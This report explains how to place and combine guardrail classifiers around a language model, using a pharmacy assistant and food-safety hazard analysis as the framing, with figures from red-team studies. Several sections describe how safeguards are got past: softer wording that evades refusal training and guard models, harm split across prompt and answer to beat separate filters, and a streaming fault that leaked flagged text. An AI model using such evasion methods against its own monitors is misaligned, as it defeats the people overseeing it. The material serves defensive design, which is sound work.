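# Where to Place Guardrail Classifiers in Language Model Systems, and How to Monitor Them

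## What are guardrail classifiers, and what is hazard analysis in food production?

A guardrail classifier, or guard model, scores text entering or leaving a language model for a defined harm, so that the surrounding software can block the text, let it through or send it to a person for review. Food producers use hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) to decide which steps of a process need a control, what each control must achieve and what staff do when it fails. Companies that run language models face similar decisions. They can put checks in half a dozen places, but each check takes time and money and blocks some harmless requests. A check that worked at launch may also stop working later without anyone noticing.

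### One request through a language model service

Suppose an online pharmacy has an assistant with ordinary features, built on a language model. It answers customers' questions, searches the leaflets that manufacturers pack with their medicines, and can place refill orders for existing prescriptions. A customer writes, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets? And please reorder the tablets."

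That message is the prompt. The software adds it after the pharmacy's standing instructions (which medicines the assistant may discuss, when to send people to a pharmacist) and the earlier turns of the conversation, and the model receives everything as one long text.

In the next step, retrieval, the software searches the leaflet library for passages on ibuprofen and on the customer's tablets and adds the best matches to the same text. The model's input now contains writing from the pharmacy, the customer and the manufacturers, and only the model's training inclines it to follow some of this as instructions and use the rest as information.

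The model then generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many current models first write out reasoning that the customer may never see.

The model has to use a tool to reorder the tablets. It writes a structured request that names a function, a product and a quantity, and ordinary software carries out the request. At this step the service changes something outside the conversation, because a parcel leaves a warehouse. The result goes back to the model, which may then write more text or call another tool, so generation and tool use can alternate several times before the customer sees anything.

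The software then delivers the answer. Many services stream it to the screen while the model is still writing, so a check there that waits for the full text comes too late to block the first lines. Last, the software writes the prompt, the leaflet passages, the tool calls and the answer to a log. By then any bad answer has already been delivered, but the log is the only place where the pharmacy can examine thousands of conversations together.

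### Score, threshold, action

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes the prevailing design as a dedicated model that reads a prompt, and optionally the response, checks it against a list of hazards, and returns a verdict. Shieldstral, which the French AI company Mistral released in August 2026, is a good example because it also shows the number behind its verdict. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), each call to the classifier has three parts: a description of the setting and how strict to be, one yes-or-no question, and the content to judge. For the pharmacy, the question might be "Does this message ask for a prescription medicine without a prescription?"

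The classifier replies with a single token, but the software looks past the word to how probable the model made "yes" and how probable it made "no". Eisele (2026), in *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, a developer's guide to building such checks, gives the formula, with z standing for the log probability of each word:

score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose the classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20, with the remainder spread over other tokens. The score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The software flags messages that score above a threshold, so it flags this message at a threshold of 0.7 and lets it pass at 0.8. The pharmacy sets the threshold and separately decides whether to refuse a flagged message, hold the order for a pharmacist, or answer and mark the conversation for later review.

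Mistral says the score is calibrated, which should mean that about three quarters of messages scoring 0.75 break the policy. This is the company's claim about its own product, and it can hold for a given pharmacy only to the extent that the pharmacy's customers write like the people in Mistral's test data.

Any threshold produces a mix of two errors. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the classifier fails to flag, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in finance, medicine and law, tested guard models including Aegis-Guard-D, a 2024 model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). When its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless content, Aegis-Guard-D caught 50.4% of harmful medical prompts and 18.1% of harmful medical answers. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught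 73.0% of the prompts and 54.3% of the answers. Newer models may well do much better, but any classifier that makes mistakes has some tradeoff of this kind. For a pharmacy that receives 100,000 harmless messages a day, the 5% setting would wrongly stop 5,000 of them instead of 1,000.

The difficult cases are harmless and harmful prompts with similar wording. A parent who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler uses nearly the same words as someone who means harm. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the paper behind a recent open guard model, many synthetic training sets contain too few harmless prompts that differ from harmful ones only in intent.

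Guard models work alongside two other safeguards. One is refusal training, in which developers train the main model itself to decline harmful requests. Because the same weights produce both refusals and answers, there is no separate score to log or adjust, and the pharmacy can tune refusals only by rewording the model's instructions. If refusal training is the only safeguard, a jailbreak (an input written to make a model give help it is meant to refuse) just has to get past the main model. A guard model reads the text separately, and the pharmacy can replace it without changing the main model. But it is also a learned model that makes errors, and some of them may be the same errors the main model makes.

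Fixed rules are the other safeguard. A cap of one refill per prescription per month should stay a fixed rule, because ordinary software can check it exactly and consistently with very little computation. A list of forbidden words is also a fixed rule, but it works poorly for a pharmacy, where many leaflets contain the word "overdose". Learned classifiers can have the same fault. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a guard model that relies on keywords will catch many unsafe prompts but also turn away harmless users.

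### Guard models in late 2026

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is a language model fine-tuned to read a conversation alongside a list of hazard categories and return "safe" or "unsafe", with any categories violated. ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and WildGuard followed the same design in 2024. All four are now outdated, though researchers still use them as baselines.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and was trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, according to *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that reason before they answer. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard (2026) puts more weight on reasoning about the case. *HaloGuard 1.0* (July 2026) has open weights and covers many languages. It follows Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025), whose developers wrote safety rules in plain language and used them to generate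 training data. Mistral's Shieldstral (August 2026) has 3 billion parameters, judges images as well as text, and fits on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Mistral says it matches open guard models up to seven times its size.

The newer models differ most visibly in who writes the policy. Llama Guard already read its category list from the prompt, but Mistral argues that most guard models still have a fixed set of harms trained into their weights and need retraining for a new setting. Among the guard models that *TRACE* compares, only four (NemotronGuard, PolyGuard, GPTSafeGuard and YuFeng-XGuard) sort prompts into risk categories that the user defines. This matters for the pharmacy because a general list of harms may treat every question about drug doses as suspect, and the pharmacy exists partly to answer such questions. Eisele built a small demonstration service in which one answering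 model serves both a public support desk and an internal security lab. Each has its own written policy, and Shieldstral checks every accepted request before and after generation.

Researchers test these guard models and companies can download them, but they may not be the ones companies run. The large laboratories use their own classifiers, which outsiders cannot inspect in the same way.

### Why food producers stopped relying on the finished product

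HACCP began with food for astronauts. *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* (Stier and Sperber, 2009) recounts that the Pillsbury Company joined the American space programme as a contractor in 1959. Its lead scientist, the microbiologist Howard Bauman, worked with the US Army's laboratories in Natick, Massachusetts, and with Paul Lachance of NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston. Lachance set strict limits on microbes in any food taken into space. Producers usually showed that food met such limits by testing the finished product, but laboratory tests destroyed the samples, and so much food went to testing that little remained to eat. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* adds that early in the Gemini programme, the team destroyed one batch after another when tests turned up irregularities.

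Testing finished food was wasteful, and it was also likely to miss rare contamination. If one pack in a thousand carries a pathogen and the laboratory test never errs, a plant that tests 60 packs will find nothing wrong about 94% of the time (0.999 to the power of 60). It would have to test roughly 3,000 packs for a 95% chance of catching even one bad one. *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), written by the National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods (NACMCF) and published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), warns that producers can seldom take enough samples to detect low levels of pathogens reliably, and that an inadequate sampling plan gives a false sense of security. Microbiological tests are also slow. The committee notes that dairies secure the safety of pasteurised milk by measuring the time and temperature of heating, rather than by testing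 the heated milk for surviving pathogens.

The alternative came from engineering. From 1963 the Apollo Program Office sent its contractors reliability guidelines that drew on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a military method for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would result. The guidelines were for spacecraft hardware, but NASA also counted food as critical to the mission, so Lachance and Bauman applied them to food. They arrived at three principles: analyse the hazards, identify the points in the process where they can be controlled, and monitor those points.

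Commercial use followed slowly, mostly after something had gone wrong. Pillsbury adopted the system for its own products after glass turned up in farina, a cereal many parents fed to infants. Botulism from canned soup killed two people in 1971, and by 1973 the FDA had rules in force for low-acid canned food. A 1993 *E. coli* outbreak led to rules for meat and poultry. Pillsbury also added two principles to the system, on critical limits and corrective actions, and 1992 reports from NACMCF and its international counterpart added two more, on verification and documentation.

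It is hard to say how much illness hazard analysis has prevented because, as an FDA adviser quoted by NASA points out, health authorities became better at detecting outbreaks in the same years that producers became better at preventing them. Between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s, the number of known *Salmonella* outbreaks generally rose while the number of confirmed cases in those outbreaks fell. This is encouraging, but the figures don't come from a controlled comparison.

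### The seven principles on a cooked-chicken line

The international reference is the Codex Alimentarius, a collection of food standards under the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. Its document CXC 1-1969, *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022), defines the terms and lists the seven principles. The example below is a factory that receives raw chicken, cooks it in a tunnel oven, chills it, slices it and packs it. The figures in the example are only illustrative.

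1. Conduct a hazard analysis. The team draws the line as a flow diagram, walks the floor to confirm it, and lists for each step what could make someone ill. Raw chicken may carry *Salmonella*. Some bacteria form spores that survive the oven and grow if the meat cools slowly. A slicer blade may break and leave metal behind, or a dirty one may pass on *Listeria*. The team then decides which hazards are significant, meaning reasonably likely to reach an unacceptable level if nobody controls them.

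2. Determine the critical control points. A critical control point is a step at which the producer applies a control essential to containing a significant hazard. Cooking is one here, for *Salmonella*, and chilling is another, for the spores. How a team decides which steps qualify is a subject in itself, with decision trees of its own.

3. Establish validated critical limits. A critical limit is the observable or measurable value that separates acceptable from unacceptable operation. Say that the core of every piece must reach 75 °C and stay there for 30 seconds. NACMCF works through the same problem for beef patties, with 155 °F (about 68 °C) for 16 seconds, and describes two ways to enforce it. One plant measures the patties as they leave the oven. Another sets limits on oven temperature, humidity, belt speed and patty thickness, which together guarantee the core temperature. Neither plant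 counts bacteria. Each puts its limit on a stand-in that a worker can read off in seconds.

4. Monitor the critical control points. Probes record the core temperature, continuously if possible. Good monitoring picks up a downward drift in time for staff to adjust the oven before the chicken falls below the limit, and it picks up an actual breach quickly enough for them to find the affected meat.

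5. Establish corrective actions in advance. At 10:40 a probe reads 71 °C. Staff hold everything cooked since the last good reading at 10:30 and cook it again or destroy it. They find the cause, perhaps a belt running too fast, and write down what they did.

6. Validate the plan, then verify that it works. Validation is evidence, gathered before use, that the control can contain the hazard if it works as designed: for instance, a study showing that 75 °C for 30 seconds kills enough *Salmonella* in the thickest piece at the coldest spot of the oven. Verification checks during use that the control is in fact working as designed. Someone calibrates the probes, reviews the records and samples the product, and *General Principles of Food Hygiene* wants that to be a different person from the one who does the monitoring. NACMCF files validation under verification, but the Codex definitions keep the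 two apart, which is more useful here, because a control can pass either test and fail the other.

7. Keep documentation and records. The factory keeps the hazard analysis with its reasons, the evidence behind each limit, the temperature logs and every deviation. An inspector who sees only one day on the floor can then judge the other days as well.

A hazard plan depends on good general practice, so *General Principles of Food Hygiene* requires prerequisite programmes first, such as cleaning, pest control, staff hygiene and training. In software, access control and patching would have that role. Stier and Sperber attribute most food safety failures at companies with HACCP to lapses in sanitation and similar basics, not to defects in the HACCP system. They also note that HACCP suits processes with a definitive control, such as pasteurisation, but cannot make fresh produce or raw meat free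 of pathogens, because no such step exists for those foods. Much of the comparison with language models therefore depends on whether a learned classifier is closer to a definitive control, like pasteurisation, or to a step that only reduces the hazard, like washing lettuce.

### From food to software

In *Cybersecurity Is Like Food Safety*, an essay that does not discuss AI, the Dutch software developer Bert Hubert argues that organisations try to prevent hacking by buying products, whereas kitchens have learned that refrigerators and colour-coded cutting boards help only if people use them properly every day and check that they do. He lists other similarities: an invisible enemy, infection through suppliers, and the ability of one careless employee to undo everyone else's work. He is most impressed by how HACCP treats measurement. Under one rule he cites, staff must keep hot food at 57 °C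 or above and check it every four hours, or else label it with a time for throwing it away, so a kitchen that forgets to measure has broken the rule however hot the food was. Few software teams hold themselves to a similar rule about checking.

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, compares AI with the nuclear energy, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. Behrens and Özcan find that in those four industries, government agencies commonly define what level of risk is acceptable, companies must demonstrate that their products meet it, and outside inspectors check repeatedly. They say AI developers mostly governed themselves. That account is partly out of date, since it lists among existing measures a US executive order that the government revoked in January 2025. The report also covers how much risk a society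 should accept from advanced AI, rather than where a pharmacy should put its checks.

Engineers have applied other hazard methods more directly to AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which maps what controls what in a system and looks for harmful interactions, to a published safety case for AI. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects strategies from older industries for use in systems built on language models, including FMEA, the method NASA's food team borrowed from. These methods do not seem to be widely used. The STPA study notes that the companies building the most advanced models do not describe any structured hazard analysis in detail, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper on software with machine-learning parts, says that practitioners rarely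 adopt FMEA or STPA.

A short search in October 2026 found no published HACCP plan for a language model service, so using HACCP to place and monitor guardrail classifiers is a proposal rather than an established practice. The pharmacy would list its hazards at each stage from prompt to log, identify the few essential checks, and write down in advance what limit each check must meet and what staff do when one fails.

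## What can a classifier detect at each point around the model?

To decide which checks are essential, the pharmacy needs to know what a check at each stage could detect and whether there would still be time to act. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, sorts guardrails by whether they work before, during or after the model's computation, and by whether they judge single tokens, whole texts or whole sessions. In practice, a company has six positions to choose from.

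| Position | What the classifier reads | What it cannot read | What the service can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The customer's message and earlier turns | What the model will answer | Refuse before the model writes anything |
| Model internals | The model's activations | Harm that leaves no trace in the activations | Refuse, or stop at any token |
| Partial answer | The text so far | The rest of the answer | Stop, though the customer may have read the beginning |
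| Finished answer alone | The full answer | The question behind it | Withhold it, unless the service has streamed it |
| Whole exchange | The prompt, earlier turns and the answer | Other conversations, and what the customer does next | Stop or withhold the answer |
| Logs | Many complete conversations | Anything the service did not record | Cancel an order, suspend an account, correct the checks |

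The positions overlap. A classifier may read a partial answer with or without the prompt, and a probe can keep running while the model writes.

### The prompt

An input classifier checks a message before the main model runs, so the service can refuse a flagged message without spending compute on a response. But the classifier has to predict harm from the request, and one model may refuse a request that another would answer with instructions.

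In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. A language model judged whether each of the 41,944 answers complied with a malicious aim. Although 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious in their source datasets, only 509 of all the prompts (8.5%) drew a harmful answer from any model, and 18 drew one from all seven.

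Mishra and colleagues found that the labels on prompts and answers agreed for only 50% of pairs. This probably overstates the problem, because about five in six of the malicious labels came from collections of prompt injections, where the label means that a text tries to redirect the model, not that it asks for something dangerous. The classifier tests are more useful. After fine-tuning on these data, four of the five classifiers were right about slightly under half of the cases they flagged from the prompt alone, so most of what they blocked would have received a safe answer. However, they were trained on prompts together with answers, and a classifier trained only on prompts might do better.

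Input classifiers also miss harm that the model adds. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had annotators at Microsoft rate 1,250 prompts and answers separately for hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. In 40 cases the answer was more harmful than the prompt, and in 32 of those the prompt was harmless. Even a perfect input classifier would therefore have missed 32 of the 141 harmful answers. Of those 32, 29 were at the lowest harmful level, and all of the most severe answers followed prompts that were already harmful. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and severity, so the shares in ordinary traffic could be very different.

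A classifier's miss does no harm if the main model refuses the request. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) therefore looks separately at the requests that a model answers. Karne prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, with the same aim stated more or less openly. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the most indirect at least once in eight tries. Karne then tested four guard models on the prompts, each set to flag 1% of harmless messages. Of the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one, the guard models missed between 153 and 321, depending on the guard model.

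This is a common-mode failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Refusal training and the guard models both treated plain wording as a sign of harm, so they made errors on the same requests. The problem comes partly from the training data, not just from the classifier's position. Karne raised one guard model's catch rate on answered requests from 24% to 89% by training it on all three wordings, along with harmless requests written the same way.

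Better training may not remove every miss. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues, under cryptographic assumptions, that some filtering is computationally intractable. One argument uses time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computing time to solve. A filter with much less computing time than the model it protects may have to decide before it can work out what a text hidden in such a puzzle means. This is a theoretical worst case, and the paper doesn't estimate how often real users would send such a text.

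### The model's internals

Activations are the numbers that the main model computes internally as it processes the prompt and generates the answer. An activation probe reads them with almost no extra computation, and the service can act on the probe's score before the model generates the first word or at any later token. Only a company that runs the model itself can attach a probe, so the pharmacy cannot use one if it rents its model from a supplier that returns only text.

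Monitors that read the model's activations also miss many harmful requests when the wording is mild. Karne tested three of these monitors on the same 344 requests, and they missed 259 to 270, more than any guard model except Llama Guard 3. He also measured how strongly the activations indicated harm. This signal weakened as the wording softened, and it was weakest for the requests that the model went on to answer. A probe that relies on it therefore tends to miss the same requests that the model fails to refuse.

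Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report better results at Anthropic. Their probe on Claude Sonnet 4 almost matched a separate fine-tuned classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard). The probe's scores also differed more from that classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores differed from each other. The studies are compatible, because Karne's probes read only the request, whereas Anthropic's also reads the activations while the model writes its answer. Anthropic's probe also covers a narrower subject, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Probes may well help mainly once there is some answer to read, but neither study tests that separately.

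### A partial answer

A service that streams its answers has to classify them before they are complete. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built an output classifier that updates its score at every token and stops the stream when the score passes the threshold, though text already on the customer's screen stays there. In their red-team trial, a software fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one apparent success depended on this fault. Blocking harmful output in a stream therefore depends on the surrounding software stopping the stream promptly as well as on the classifier.

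Mishra and colleagues tested how much of an answer a classifier needs by giving five classifiers the prompt and increasingly long beginnings of the answer. With 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-answer score, although they had not been trained on partial text. For four of the five, most of the gain came in the first tenth of the answer.

This is probably because models tend to open with either a refusal or a sign that they will comply. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* cites earlier research arguing that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising how refusals begin, without being good at recognising harm. It would be less reliable when an answer starts well and goes wrong later. For example, the pharmacy's assistant might give four accurate sentences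 about ibuprofen and blood pressure, then a wrong dose in the fifth. A check that stopped after the first third of the answer would miss the error.

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that harmful text can appear after the last check. They did not run a monitor that stops answers, so their results do not show how much harmful text a customer would read before the answer was stopped. A service can hold back the opening tokens until they pass a check, which adds a short delay.

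### The finished answer alone

An output classifier reads everything that the customer is about to read, and the wording of the request cannot mislead it. It can catch the harmful additions that Hu and colleagues found in responses to harmless prompts. If the service holds the response until the classifier has finished, it can withhold the whole response.

Some designs leave this check out. In *Bridging the Safety Gap*, Han, Avestimehr and He (2025) describe a system that checks prompts for harm but checks answers only for invented facts. They reason that well-developed models seldom write unsafe text. Karne's results suggest this is too optimistic. Two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests that the model answered only in a softer form.

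Independent studies disagree about how well classifiers judge answers:

- Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 systems from 17 developers, with separate datasets for prompts and answers. On this kind of content moderation the best systems caught 93% to 96% of harmful cases.
- Hu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to grade texts against a published rubric. It missed about 8% of harmful labels on prompts and 52% on answers. Of the labels it marked harmful on answers, only 23% were right.
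- *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested a defence called AutoDefense, which checks only the model's output, on jailbreak prompts that had already produced unsafe answers. It caught 47.3%. The figure comes from the developers of a competing system.

Much of the gap between *BELLS-O* and the Microsoft study probably comes from the test material. Waibl and colleagues started from unambiguous requests, used a permissive model to write the harmful answers, and then paraphrased them, which removed hedges. Hu and colleagues used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, many of which mention a harm to explain it or warn about it. Educational framing accounted for 47% of the graders' errors on answers, and alarming words in acceptable text for another 43%. Harmful answers were also much rarer than harmful prompts in the Microsoft study, which by itself makes a larger share of alarms false but cannot explain why the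 miss rate rose.

The Microsoft result is more relevant to the pharmacy because the pharmacy's assistant has to give warnings like "more than this amount can damage your liver". An output classifier has to allow that sentence but block one that recommends the same amount.

### Prompt and answer together

Suppose a customer asks, "Can I take sixteen 500 mg paracetamol tablets a day?" and the assistant replies, "Yes, that's fine." The usual limit for adults is eight. The assistant has made a dangerous mistake without anyone attacking the system, and separate filters on the question and the reply would both pass it.

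The input classifier should pass the question, because the correct reply ("No, eight at most") protects the customer. The output classifier should pass "Yes, that's fine", because it is the correct reply to someone who asks about two tablets. Any pair of separate filters that allows both good exchanges must also allow the bad one, at any thresholds. An exchange classifier reads the question and reply together, so it can flag the bad exchange and pass the good ones if it has learned the dose limit.

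The argument shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. It also applies to deliberate misuse, because someone who wants harmful help may look for exchanges in which neither the prompt nor the answer appears harmful on its own. Sharma and colleagues anticipated part of the problem in 2025 and trained their input classifier to block prompts whose answers nobody could understand without the prompt, so that the output classifier would not have to judge those answers.

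Mishra and colleagues measured how much classifiers improve when they see the model's answer as well as the prompt. Their score runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing would get about 0.04. A fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 scored 0.05 on prompts alone and 0.885 on prompts with answers. The other four classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51 on prompts alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the five gained little from the answers, and two of those three were built to detect prompt injections. An existing input classifier may therefore need fine-tuning to benefit from seeing answers, although Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's input classifiers worked well on whole exchanges without special training.

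None of these independent studies directly compares an exchange classifier with a pair of separate filters. Mishra and colleagues did not test answers without prompts, and Hu and colleagues leave a controlled comparison of prompt-only and answer-aware moderation to future work. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which tested its own systems.

### Anthropic's experiment with an exchange classifier

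Newer work builds on Anthropic's 2025 design, which is now mainly of historical interest. Sharma and colleagues placed an input classifier before the model and a streaming output classifier after it. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of red-teaming against an early version, no report contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. That version was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later version, for chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and inference cost by 23.7%.

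Sharma and colleagues also tested the effect of adding each classifier, using a sample of prompts from the red-team programme. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with refusal training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. So the output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. They replayed old attacks against each arrangement, and attackers who knew about an arrangement might have tried something else.

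Further testing found attacks that got past the pair of classifiers. Some used prompts in which no single part looked harmful, and others produced answers whose meaning was clear only with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with one exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then re-evaluates the growing answer in batches, each time with the conversation before it. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and paid red-teamers to attack them. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

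| | Separate input and output classifiers | One exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| 95% interval for that rate | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Relative classifier cost | 100% | 150% |
| Refusals on production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Model behind the classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |

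The discovery rate was about half as high for the exchange classifier, but the counts are small. The intervals in the table were calculated for this report from the published counts, using the Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count of rare, independent events varies by chance. A count of 13 is compatible with a true average between 6.9 and 22.2, and a count of 2 with one between 0.24 and 7.2. Dividing these ranges by 695 and 226 (the queries in thousands) gives the intervals per thousand queries. The exchange classifier's interval is wide and contains nearly all of the other.

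Overlapping intervals do not prove that two rates are equal, so it also helps to calculate how likely the result would be by chance. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of all queries. If both systems were equally strong, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. Two or fewer would have turned up there about one time in four, so the result could easily be luck. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats queries as independent, when one skilled red-teamer may send thousands of related ones.

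The systems also guarded different models, as the table shows. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since their earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine how robust the whole system is. The size of the classifier is a more serious difference. The older pair used a small language model to judge the answers, while the new system used a larger one, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, which is also why it cost about 50% more. Some or all of the improvement could come from the larger model rather than from reading the prompt and answer together. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to give the same large model the answers alone.

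A few other figures also favor the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 self-reported hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did, and it took 100 hours. Cunningham and colleagues built two later systems that also judge whole exchanges. Together, the three exchange systems had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, or 0.008 per thousand. However, the two later systems used newer classifiers, and their red team had different rewards and some different questions.

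The argument about separate filters therefore supports the exchange classifier more strongly than this experiment does. That argument is sound for any harm that depends on both halves of the exchange. It is still uncertain how much the pharmacy would gain in practice, and whether the gain would justify spending 50% more on classifiers.

Even a classifier that reads the whole exchange may fail to connect its turns. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) notes that harm developed over several turns remains particularly difficult for existing guardrails.

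### The logs

A log review can reveal patterns that span several conversations. For example, one person might order the same medicine through several accounts, in conversations that are each harmless on their own. No classifier that reads a single conversation could detect this. The pharmacy can still cancel the parcels before they leave the warehouse if a reviewer finds the pattern the same afternoon, but it has to contact the customer if the reviewer finds it a week later.

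The pharmacy can also use its logs to find out what the live classifiers miss. The measure in Karne requires knowing which requests the model answered, and an input classifier's scores don't include that. If the log keeps prompts, scores and answers together, the pharmacy can run a slower classifier over a sample each night and have a pharmacist read the answers it flags.

Reviewers can examine only the data the service has kept. Activations take up so much space that Cunningham and colleagues found it cheaper to recompute them for training than to store them, so a later review will usually have only text. Conversations about medicines are also health records, and privacy rules may require the pharmacy to delete them before anyone notices a pattern that develops slowly.

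## How should several classifiers be combined, and at what cost?

The pharmacy could put a classifier at every position from prompt to log and run all of them on every message. Each would add cost, most would add delay, and a harmless customer would have to get past all of them. These burdens grow faster or slower depending on the order of the checks and what the service does when they disagree.

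### In series, in parallel or in a cascade

Serial checks run one after another, so their delays add up. Parallel checks read the same text at the same time, so the total delay is only that of the slowest. A cascade checks everything with a classifier that uses little compute and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, whose first layer used little compute and quickly rejected most candidates.

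*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares the speed and cost of guardrail classifiers. The fastest, a support vector machine (an older method, used here with word frequencies), takes 3.4 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor (CPU) and costs $0.17 per million prompts. The most expensive, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, takes 48.5 milliseconds per prompt on a graphics processor (GPU) and costs $13.54 per million.

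| Arrangement of the two | Average delay | Cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 51.9 ms | $13.71 |
| Parallel | 48.5 ms | $13.71 |
| Cascade, 10% escalated | 8.3 ms | $1.52 |

An escalated prompt in the cascade is still delayed by the full 51.9 milliseconds. Few customers would notice that delay, but other checks are slower, including some simple rules. The filter for malicious links that Han and colleagues put after their model takes 1.06 seconds per query, probably because it looks the links up with an outside service.

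The pharmacy can hide the delay of an input classifier by letting the main model start its answer while the classifier is still running. If the classifier flags the prompt, the service discards what the model has written. This wastes a little computation on refused requests. It works only while the model is writing text, because the service can't discard an order that has already gone to the warehouse.

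Combining classifiers also changes the error rates. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If the service blocks whatever either one flags, it misses only the 1% of harmful messages that both miss, and it wrongly blocks about 2% of harmless ones. A plain cascade of the same two classifiers blocks only what both flag, so it would miss 19% of harmful messages and wrongly block 0.01% of harmless ones.

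For this reason the first stage of a cascade needs a low threshold. If it misses only 2% of harmful messages and escalates 10% of harmless ones, the whole cascade misses 11.8% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. The second classifier alone would miss slightly fewer harmful messages. A plain cascade therefore saves money and wrongly blocks fewer customers, but it cannot catch anything its second stage would have missed.

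### Holding an answer back or releasing it in pieces

Checks on the answer cause a different kind of delay, because the model has to write the text first. Suppose the pharmacy's model writes 50 tokens per second and an answer has 300 tokens. If the service holds the answer until a classifier has read all of it, the customer waits six seconds, plus the time for the check, before seeing any text.

The service can instead release the answer in pieces of, say, 25 tokens, checking each piece before showing it. The customer sees the first words after the half second it takes to write the first piece, plus the time for one check. Later pieces appear as fast as the model writes them, as long as the classifier keeps up. The customer never sees a flagged piece but has already seen the pieces before it. The fastest option is to show each token as soon as it is written and check each piece afterward.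 If a check takes a tenth of a second, the customer may see up to 30 tokens of a bad passage, 25 from the piece being checked and five more that the model writes during the check.

An exchange classifier judges each new piece of text together with everything before it. Rereading the whole conversation each time would take a lot of computation, so Cunningham and colleagues cache the computation for text the classifier has already read.

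Whether to stream an answer or hold it depends on how the harm builds up. Long instructions for something dangerous lose much of their use if the service stops them halfway, but a wrong dose does its harm in one line. The pharmacy might stream answers about delivery times and hold answers that contain a dose, at least until the sentence with the dose has passed the check. It also has to hold any answer it intends to correct. Han and colleagues' system rewrites answers that contain invented facts, which it can do only because it waits for the model to finish.

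Published catch rates can hide this choice. Cunningham and colleagues, in their tests on recorded attacks, count an attack as stopped if the classifier flags it at any point while the model writes, even near the end. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

### What a cascade costs

Let c1 be the cost of the first stage per message, c2 the cost of the second, and e the share of messages that the service escalates. The average cost is:

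cost = c1 + e·c2

Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage system from two exchange classifiers. They fine-tuned the second from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first is an internal Anthropic model with about a third of its size and cost. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming, and about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. With c2 as the unit of cost:

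1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

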